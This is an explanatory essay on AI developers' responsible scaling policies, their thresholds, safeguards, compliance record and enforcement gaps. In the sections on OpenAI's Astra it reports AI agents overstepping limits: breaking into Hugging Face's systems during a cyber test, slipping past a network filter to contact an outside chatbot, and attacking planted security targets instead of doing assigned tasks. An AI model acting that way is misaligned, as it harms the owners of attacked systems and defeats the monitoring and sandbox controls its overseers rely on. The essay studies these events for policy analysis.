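# Responsible scaling policies as self-regulation: enforcement, thresholds and speed of revision

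## What is a responsible scaling policy, and what does it commit a company to?

A responsible scaling policy is a public document in which an AI developer states which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what protective measures it will apply once a model has them. "Scaling" means raising AI systems' capabilities, mainly by training larger models with more data and computing power. The policies cover catastrophic harm, such as a pandemic from an engineered pathogen; companies deal with fraud, bias and other everyday harms separately. Developers adopt these policies voluntarily and give them different names. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

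Responsible scaling policies all make if-then commitments of the form "if a model can do X, then we will have safeguard Y in place before going on". The "if" half is a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards. The "then" half is the safeguards themselves, which guard against misuse of the model, theft of its weights (the numbers produced by training, which anyone who has them can use to run the model) and harmful behaviour by the model itself.

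METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued for this conditional form in its proposal *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It reasoned that people who disagree about how near the danger is can still agree on such a promise. If the worried side is right, tests will find the dangerous abilities and development will halt until protections catch up; otherwise, tests will find nothing and work will continue. METR added that the tests must be accurate enough to tell the two cases apart.

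### One cycle, from threat to safeguard

A threat model describes who could do what harm, and how. METR's example is biological weapons. Someone with enough expertise in biology could probably build a dangerous weapon today, and a language model might make that expertise widely available by guiding a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols.

The developer defines a threshold for the threat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets it at the point where a model can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. The word "significantly" matters because a textbook also helps a little. The threshold concerns uplift, which is how much having the model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task.

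The developer then tests its models against the thresholds. A model that fails a task at the first attempt may succeed if the tester lets it reason step by step, or draws many answers from it and keeps the best. Bringing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and too little of it makes a model look safer than it is. Models also improve between rounds of tests, so the developer needs a margin. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer in scale between a tested model and the threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced that figure with informal estimates of near-term gains, saying that the science of evaluation could not support a precise one.

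At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the model has reached the threshold. The evidence is not always conclusive. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

Those safeguards were the first use of ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which are numbered sets of safeguards. On its policy page Anthropic had described the planned defence against misuse in October 2024 as four layers:

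- access controls that depend on who the customer is;
- classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers as they pass;
- slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards;
- a procedure for closing newly found jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get round a model's restrictions.

The plans to protect the model weights from theft included requiring several people to authorise any access and using fake weights as decoys.

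If the safeguards are not ready, the developer must hold back, and in METR's scheme the restriction depends on which safeguard is missing. A developer that cannot prevent misuse must not deploy the model, even inside the company. One that cannot protect the weights must secure them as well as it can and stop developing further models with the same ability until its security is good enough. The second restriction is far more burdensome because it extends beyond release to training.

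### Origin and spread

METR, then called ARC Evals, had been discussing the idea with several parties when Anthropic published the first RSP on 19 September 2023. METR's proposal, published a week later, listed five things a good policy should contain: limits (the observations that would make further scaling unsafe), protections, evaluation, response (including readiness to pause) and accountability. Accountability, which the cycle above leaves out, covers how outsiders can see that a company is keeping its word and how the company avoids changing the policy in a rushed or opaque way.

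METR also suggested what is now called a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards or make them conditional on what rivals do. In METR's version, a company could continue scaling if others' conduct had made the risk unacceptable and it had exhausted other remedies, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

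OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("frontier" usually refers to the most capable models of the day). They promised to publish safety frameworks, to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company would therefore choose and state its own risk tolerance, the greatest probability of a given harm that a developer or society will accept. The commitments were voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them. By late 2025 at least twelve companies had published policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

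The policies have similar structures but use different terms. OpenAI's second framework, published in April 2025, sorts abilities into "High", which requires safeguards before deployment, and "Critical", which also requires them during development. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its rules. Google DeepMind, which published the third version of its policy in September 2025, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

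### What a current policy contains

Anthropic's RSP has changed more than most. Version 3.4, in effect from 8 July 2026, is the ninth since 2023, and a tenth may follow. In early November, Anthropic was considering an update meant to preserve human control over the development of new models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* (2026), which relayed a TechCrunch report on a stock-market filing. The core of version 3.4 is a three-column table, shortened below.

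| Capability threshold | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What Anthropic recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Known chemical or biological weapons:** the model significantly helps people with basic technical training | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe, through the product or through stolen weights |
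| **Novel chemical or biological weapons:** the model can stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists, for a team with millions of dollars | Extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses; send policymakers advice on detection and response | The same argument, against well-funded attackers; probably security near RAND's level SL4, meant to withstand most operations by the most capable state hackers |
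| **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings:** people rely heavily on the model, and it could plausibly commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe | Describe abilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk in Risk Reports | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| **Automated research:** the model replaces large research teams or dramatically speeds up their work | Ambitious security research; logs of all critical development work; alignment assessments; better internal attack testing; externally reviewed Risk Reports | A strong argument that neither state-backed users nor insiders, up to the chief executive, gain significant help towards catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause it themselves |

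Anthropic presents the middle column as plans it expects to achieve whatever its rivals do, but it writes of the items in the right-hand column that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk at acceptable levels. Version 3.0 removed that commitment in February 2026.

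Anthropic's commitments in the middle column promise less about outcomes further down the table, as the abilities grow. For known weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its own industry-wide standard continuously, though it gives no guarantee against attackers who adapt. For automated research, it lists more work than in any other row but declines to guarantee any level of safety for AI so advanced. The commitments keep their if-then form, but in the last row the "then" is a programme of work, and completing it would not by itself show that the model is safe.

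That row also shows how exact a threshold can be. Anthropic counts it as met if models could replace its whole research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. For the second route, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double the baseline rate, meaning two years' progress in one, and must find it plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. In Anthropic's illustration, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, so effective scale grows 9 times. Two such years give growth of 81 times, so meeting the threshold by this route would require roughly that much growth within one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily suffice, because it might not double the rate of progress.

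In November 2026 Anthropic judged that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article, quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company based that finding on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before the filing, in the technical report on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The distinction matters because version 3.4 requires Anthropic to obtain a full outside review when a Risk Report covers a model that has itself met the threshold and the public version omits important information. As the policy is worded, a finding about future models does not trigger this requirement.

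Two kinds of publication accompany the table. The first is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must issue every three to six months. It must describe the models' capabilities, the safeguards and the residual risk, which is what remains once the safeguards are working, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic bases its case about misaligned models on eight numbered claims, the first of which is that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Anthropic may also argue from marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already possible with other models and tools. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

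The other publication is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that Anthropic grades publicly but says are not hard commitments. One goal was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would at least match all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

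A company can also do more than its policy requires. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that at the end of November Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Version 3.4 of its RSP contains no such waiting period, and Anthropic can end such a measure without amending the RSP.

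### Self-regulation and external enforcement

This is self-regulation, because the company writes its own rules and oversees its own compliance. External enforcement means that someone outside the company can check compliance and impose a penalty or a halt. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy includes several checks. Staff can report breaches anonymously, at least 200 employees receive each Risk Report unredacted, and about once a year a third party examines whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, though not whether the results were safe.

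Outside reviewers of the Risk Reports may publish their disagreements, as the nonprofit METR did in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Nothing in version 3.4 obliges Anthropic to act on a reviewer's view. The board can also change the policy after consulting the trust, and has to publish the new text only by the day it takes effect. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its commitments, although readers easily took them for binding.

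The people who devised these policies have not claimed that self-regulation is enough. METR wrote in 2023 that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation. Anthropic writes in version 3.4 of its policy that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation with compulsory risk assessment, audits and limits on how fast AI systems improve their successors. Some laws, including California's SB 53, already refer to company policies.

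Where no such law applies, the value of a responsible scaling policy depends on three questions. The first is whether a company will keep an expensive promise when it can rewrite the terms and is the only judge of whether it has kept them. The second is whether the thresholds are so high that safeguards arrive after the danger does. METR also worried about the opposite error, because tests that constantly raise false alarms would be of little use. The third is whether fast revision is an advantage over legislation. Nine versions in under three years suggest that a company can fix a badly drafted threshold within weeks, which few legislatures could do, but the same procedure lets it loosen a duty that has become inconvenient.

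## Have companies done what their policies said?

As far as outsiders can tell, companies mostly did what their responsible scaling policies required between September 2023 and December 2026. This is weaker evidence for the policies than it sounds, because a company may take the same step for other reasons, such as a scandal, a legal risk or a rival's example. For each step, it helps to ask whether the written policy called for it and whether it followed a test result or some other event.

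### Anthropic's activation of ASL-3

The clearest case of a policy at work is the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, stayed below the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but improved on tests that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon. Anthropic expected later models to approach the threshold soon, so it decided to apply the ASL-3 safeguards to its next most advanced model whether or not tests showed they were needed.

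Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of these tests, including tasks about acquiring a virus. Some of the outside experts who tested the model for Anthropic reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. Anthropic was still testing Opus 4 against the threshold when it released the model, and it reserved the right to remove the safeguards if it found that the model was below the threshold.

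Anthropic called activating the higher safeguards precautionary. Its early preparation was voluntary, but given the test results it reported, its own policy required the activation. *Activating ASL3 protections* restates the rule that Anthropic must apply the higher safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, and also when the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. A company that cannot rule out the threshold has not made that determination.

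To prevent misuse, Anthropic relied mainly on the classifiers it had planned in 2024, which block a narrow range of harmful material. It trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and clearly permissible uses. The classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work reliably. Anthropic reasoned that a weapon-maker would need help over many exchanges, so a single leaked fact, such as the chemical formula of sarin, matters much less. It also paid outsiders to find universal jailbreaks and aimed to close each one within days or weeks. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers the other three kinds.

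Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the weights from theft. An employee who wants access now needs a physical security key and a stated reason, as well as a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, a low enough limit would force a thief to spend a long time copying them, giving the company a chance to notice.

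These controls address criminals, terrorists and corporate spies. The standard did not cover state hackers who single out Anthropic, or employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic settled the exclusion of employees in a revision of 14 May 2025, so it met a security standard that it had narrowed in the same month as the release.

The burdens that Anthropic named were modest and did not include a postponed release. It reported a "moderate" increase in computing but gave no figure, and it expected the classifiers to block some legitimate requests. In the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic anticipated that 5 to 10 per cent of employees would work on security, and it later reported 5.2 per cent in "security and security-adjacent roles".

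Anthropic might well have added some protection without a policy, but the policy probably made the protection broader and had it ready earlier. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all strengthened the safeguards on new models in the same year because their tests could not rule out help with biological weapons. All three had responsible scaling policies, so comparing them does not show how a company without one would have behaved. The form of Anthropic's safeguards is better evidence of the policy's effect, because the company matched its measures one by one to the policy's criteria, including the share of staff.

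### OpenAI's High ratings

OpenAI took similar precautions twice. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, as High capability in biology. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High capability in cybersecurity.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that an attacker could use.

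OpenAI's framework was less definite about a model that might be High than about one that clearly was. If a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI had to start work on the safeguards, and its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of senior staff, could recommend deeper testing. OpenAI went somewhat further than the framework required when it applied the High safeguards before determining whether the model was High.

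There are signs that the framework guided these decisions. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had set out its preparations for High biological capability in June 2025, a month before the first such rating. They included stronger safeguards, wider testing, work with outside experts and more security controls. OpenAI would have had little reason to publish such a plan in advance if it were only reacting to events.

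Neither rating prevented a launch, because OpenAI's framework lets the company release a model rated High once its safeguards are ready. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without complete safeguards, breaching the framework and therefore California law. OpenAI disputed the allegation.

### The Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra

Critical, OpenAI's highest level, was a more demanding case because its obligations begin during development. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

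A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to a product's makers) of every severity in many well-protected systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model's training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer running the browser.

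The table below sets OpenAI's main steps in 2026 beside the framework in force at the time.

| Date | What OpenAI did | What the framework required |
|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | Suspended internal access to a model trained for long tasks, after failures that its tests had missed | A review of safeguards that were not working as expected |
| July to August | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks | No pause after an incident as such |
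| 7 August | Paused Astra work that fell short of new security requirements | Additional safeguards for any model forecast to reach Critical |
| Until 28 August | Kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold | A halt to development, for a Critical model, until OpenAI had specified standards for that level |
| 1 to 3 September | Rated Astra Critical and released it with limits on advanced cyber work | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
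| Late September | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models; shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Sufficient safeguards during development and before release, if the models were Critical |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The August pauses mainly concerned this kind of training because models often use software tools during it, and so could do harm before release.

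Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow down, and that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risks. But read literally, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls for that level. OpenAI paused only the activities that did not meet its new requirements and continued some of Astra's training and evaluation.

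OpenAI has a reasonable defence. On 7 August it only suspected that Astra was Critical, and by the time it confirmed the rating it had new requirements in place. But it wrote those requirements while the work was going on. In April 2025, when it published the framework, OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical, but it did not. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewriting was under way. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. OpenAI had respected the purpose of the commitment, which was to have safeguards in place before continuing, but outsiders had no Critical standard, written in advance, against which to check those safeguards.

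### How much of the slowdown came from the framework?

A break-in in July was a second cause of the August pauses. During a test of cyber skills, OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own through software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the results from Astra as reasons for slowing down. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) also connects the pause with the break-in.

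Astra was not involved in the incident, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model Critical, so the framework's strictest rule did not cover the model that did the damage. OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards then on its products would have prevented the break-in, which suggests that the evaluation ran without them. OpenAI's monitoring focused on internal deployment and the most advanced reinforcement learning, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. The framework required protection against misaligned behaviour for High cyber models before "large-scale internal deployment", but it is not obvious that an evaluation counts as deployment.

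The steps probably had different causes. OpenAI restricted Astra on 7 August, within a day of concluding that it could not rule out Critical, and it cited the framework as its justification, so there is good reason to think the framework caused those restrictions. The two-week training pause looks more like a response to the break-in, which would have pressed any company to act. The largest training run stayed on hold until 28 August, and the public evidence is not enough to separate the two causes in that case.

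These steps were a heavier burden than Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 had been. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models, though this varied widely between tasks. Staff were expected to stop the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false.

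Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Each company was assessing itself, and both may have been right, since they were judging different models against different policies.

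### The restricted release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The restriction was narrower than the word "Critical" might suggest. OpenAI initially limited access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

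The framework required safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. It listed restricted access for trusted users as one possible method but did not prescribe this arrangement. The Safety Advisory Group advises whether the safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. For this release, OpenAI therefore both chose the safeguards and judged whether they had worked.

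OpenAI supported its judgement with its own tests. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another experiment, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and planted targets in the surrounding security systems that a model could attack instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked them in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. This is evidence of real improvement on the behaviour that caused the incident, but a company that has just learned of a failure will naturally train and test against it. On 22 September OpenAI (2026) added a note to Astra's system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests, saying it had updated some of its alignment evaluations since the release.

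### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped again within three weeks. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

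OpenAI's decisions to pause training or hold back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra are probably the most expensive safety decisions in the public record, but they are only loosely connected to its written policy. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI explained that it takes these steps when it needs more time "to meet our safety standards". Those standards included processes introduced since July, such as safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. It added that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review such decisions. If GPT-6.1 Astra was Critical, the existing framework already barred its release without sufficient safeguards, but the framework did not require the stricter evidence that OpenAI now demanded during training.

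OpenAI has since said that it chose to pause without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, and that doing so put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. Anthropic, which postponed training its next model by six weeks in November, told TechCrunch that its decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

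Both companies therefore did more than their policies clearly required. In April 2026, Anthropic had stated in version 3.1 of its RSP that it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it. Separately, when it released Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than that one, and in February 2026 it published one for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had judged that Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. The report included some of the analysis that would have been mandatory if the model had crossed the threshold.

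A supporter can fairly reply that a written policy influences conduct beyond its literal terms, because it gives staff an accepted reason to stop work and makes a pause easier to explain to investors. That may well be true of OpenAI in 2026. But the same discretion would have allowed the company to carry on without breaking any clear rule.

### Promises that companies missed

Anthropic published a list of its own shortfalls in October 2024, after the first year of its RSP:

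- It completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests, which measure how well a model works unsupervised, without updating the policy, as one reading of the text required.
- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques.
- In one area it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer that the policy then required.

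Anthropic judged that each of these lapses posed minimal risk. That is plainly true of the three-day delay, and Anthropic says the extra time produced better tests. The missing elicitation and buffer are more serious, because both affect whether a test can detect danger in time.

In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded by changing the rule. It extended the testing interval to six months, removed the ambiguity about the tasks and replaced the sixfold buffer with looser estimates. In the fourth, elicitation, the remedy was to do better by tracking the gaps. The rule changes may have been sensible, since a badly designed rule doesn't justify rushing tests. But the company assessed its own breaches and then rewrote most of the provisions it had breached. Anthropic still deserves credit for disclosing the lapses, because few of them would have been visible to outsiders.

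Google's best-known lapse was publishing a model card late. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the card, which describes the model's testing and limitations, about three weeks later. Google said the first version was experimental. A group of British parliamentarians later accused the company in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments. During the delay, people were using the model while outsiders could not check whether Google had run the tests in its Frontier Safety Framework. The delay did not show that Google had skipped them.

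Signatories of the Seoul commitments also agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Several did not, including the French developer Mistral AI. xAI, Elon Musk's company, published a draft in time and said a final version would follow within three months, but did not publish it until August.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks in the days around the deadline. Bengio and colleagues found that the number of companies with such frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve. The public deadline was enough to get companies that cared about their standing at the summit to publish, but those that ignored it faced no formal penalty.

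### How companies kept earlier promises to the White House

Responsible scaling policies are too new and too varied for a good statistical study of compliance. The nearest substitute is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which uses public information to score each company's conduct against criteria drawn from those commitments. Leading AI companies began making the commitments, which cover safety, security and public reporting, in July 2023.

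OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and Apple last with 13. The six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent, went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. All six have also published responsible scaling policies, but this does not show that the policies raised their scores. They are large, closely watched developers with staff assigned to such work, which could explain both the policies and the better results.

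The scores also combine whether a company acted with whether it told the public, and the two are hard to separate. A company that protected its model weights well but didn't disclose it would score badly. The study found some commitments so vaguely worded that it was unclear what would satisfy them, and more than two years on, public information still left it highly uncertain what companies had done. The study attributes part of the problem to the fact that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor the commitments or inform the public about progress.

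Companies that made similar voluntary promises behaved very differently, so a good record at OpenAI or Anthropic is a poor guide to what other signatories will do under responsible scaling policies. OpenAI's score of 83 per cent on this rubric also does not measure how likely it is to halt a valuable model when its framework requires it, because most of the White House commitments concerned research, testing and disclosure, which rarely require a company to give up a product.

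### What a kept promise can prove

A kept promise is stronger evidence that a company takes its policy seriously when the promise was hard to keep. Suppose, with invented figures, that a serious company keeps an easy promise 99 per cent of the time, and a company that is not serious keeps it 90 per cent of the time. Seeing the promise kept multiplies the odds that the company is serious by only 1.1 (99 divided by 90). If the figures for a difficult promise are 90 and 20 per cent, seeing it kept multiplies the odds by 4.5. Ten easy promises, if each were independent of the others, would multiply the odds by about 2.6, so keeping all ten would be weaker evidence than keeping a single difficult one.

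By that standard, most of the promises companies kept required little sacrifice. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards took real work but did not visibly delay Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI's High ratings accompanied launches. The restrictions on Astra in August 2026 are the best example so far of a written threshold that slowed a valuable model, but OpenAI still released it within four weeks, based on its own finding that the safeguards were sufficient. The longer sacrifices followed security failures or went beyond what the policies required, so they are better evidence of the companies' judgement in 2026 than of how strongly their policies bind them.

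The public record contains no case in which a policy clearly required a company to give up a major model for many months when no incident had forced it to and a rival was ready to take its customers. Until a company faces that situation, its record can show that it runs its tests, usually reports them and adds safeguards it can afford. Because the policies have rarely required large sacrifices, there is little evidence of whether companies would make them.

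## What can hold a company to its policy when no regulator does?

Where no law refers to a responsible scaling policy, a company that breaks it commits no offence. Pressure to comply must come from the company's own officers and staff, from outsiders it chooses to let in, or from investors and the public. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability from political science that helps in judging these substitutes. Under this definition, someone must be able to observe the conduct, and a competent body must be able to demand reasons for it and impose consequences. In Rost's assessment, the US Food and Drug Administration meets all three conditions for medical devices that use AI, because it reviews evidence before a device goes on sale and can later withdraw permission to sell it. A voluntary policy is also harder to enforce because the company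 can change a rule it would otherwise break.

The table applies these tests to Anthropic, whose arrangements are the best documented.

| Possible check | Can it see a breach? | Can it punish one? | Can it change the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | Yes, within the company | They propose changes |
| Board | Through reports from management | It can replace management | It approves changes |
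| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Through briefings and reviews it requests | It can replace a majority of directors | The board must consult it |
| Staff | Often, depending on their access | They can report, resign or speak out | No |
| Outside reviewers and embedded evaluators | As far as the company gives access | They can publish criticism | No |
| Press and public | Only what becomes public | They can damage the company's reputation | No |
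| Shareholders | Only what becomes public | They can sell, or sue over false statements | No; the founders hold most general votes |
| White House, under the 2026 accord | The accord sets up no inspection | The accord carries no penalty | No |

### What twelve policies promise on paper

Most developers have fewer of these checks than Anthropic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the policies of twelve companies with risk management in older high-risk industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The team, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each policy against 65 weighted criteria and gave a quotation and a reason for each score.

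The totals ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent. Each of these practices already exists somewhere in the industry, so a company cannot easily argue that any one of them is impractical, though adopting them all at once might be.

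The gap between the median and the best existing practice was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median there was 20 per cent and the best practice was 75 per cent. The corresponding figures were 21 and 54 per cent for treating risks, 16 and 47 for identifying them, and 17 and 39 for analysing them.

Of the twelve companies, only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, and it scored 75 per cent. G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned a related role and scored 25 per cent each, and the median was zero. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, in which employees independent of the managers concerned check whether the company follows its own rules.

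Vague wording also makes it hard to show that a company has broken its commitments. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development, and often left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. If a company promised only to consider a pause, and it considers one but continues development, even an observer with full access would find no breach. Many companies also promised to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the policies are better at improving a company's own risk management than at helping outsiders hold it to account.

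Vague early policies have a reasonable defence. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared them to the first version of a product, which a company releases to find out what is wrong with it. He suggested that critics should look less at rigour and more at how often a company revises its policy and whether it lists and resolves the open questions. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic and argued for its 2026 rewrite, so he has an interest in the matter. His argument is still sound where the science is immature, because nobody yet knows how to measure some of these risks. It is much weaker for governance, because a company can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without any new science.

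The study acknowledges that it scores documents, which may not reflect what a company does. Conduct can be better than the text, as when OpenAI's pauses in 2026 went beyond anything its framework clearly required, and it can also be worse. The study also measures whether a commitment is present more than how good it is, and the scoring involves judgement. The scores predate Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026. They are best read as a measure of how much an outsider could check, which on most points was very little.

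### The responsible officer and the board

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer is in the best position to notice a breach. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy and handles reports of non-compliance. The officer also interprets the policy and proposes changes to it. The officer therefore has authority when decisions are made, which few outside regulators have. But the officer may also have to judge whether their own approval of a model broke the policy, and can propose changes to the policy if it did.

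The board supervises the officer, mostly after the event. The chief executive and the officer approve each Risk Report and the development and deployment plans that depend on it. Unless marginal risk plays a major part, the board and the trust receive only the finished report. The board hears about reports of non-compliance every quarter, but is told promptly if an investigation confirms a report that involves a material safety risk.

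Anthropic's board must approve any change to the policy, so an executive cannot rewrite it alone, but this did not prevent the retreat in version 3.0. The procedure also requires the company to publish each change, which lets staff and reporters object. The newsletter writer thezvi therefore goes a little too far in concluding, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the policy ultimately rests on trust because Anthropic can change its contents at any time.

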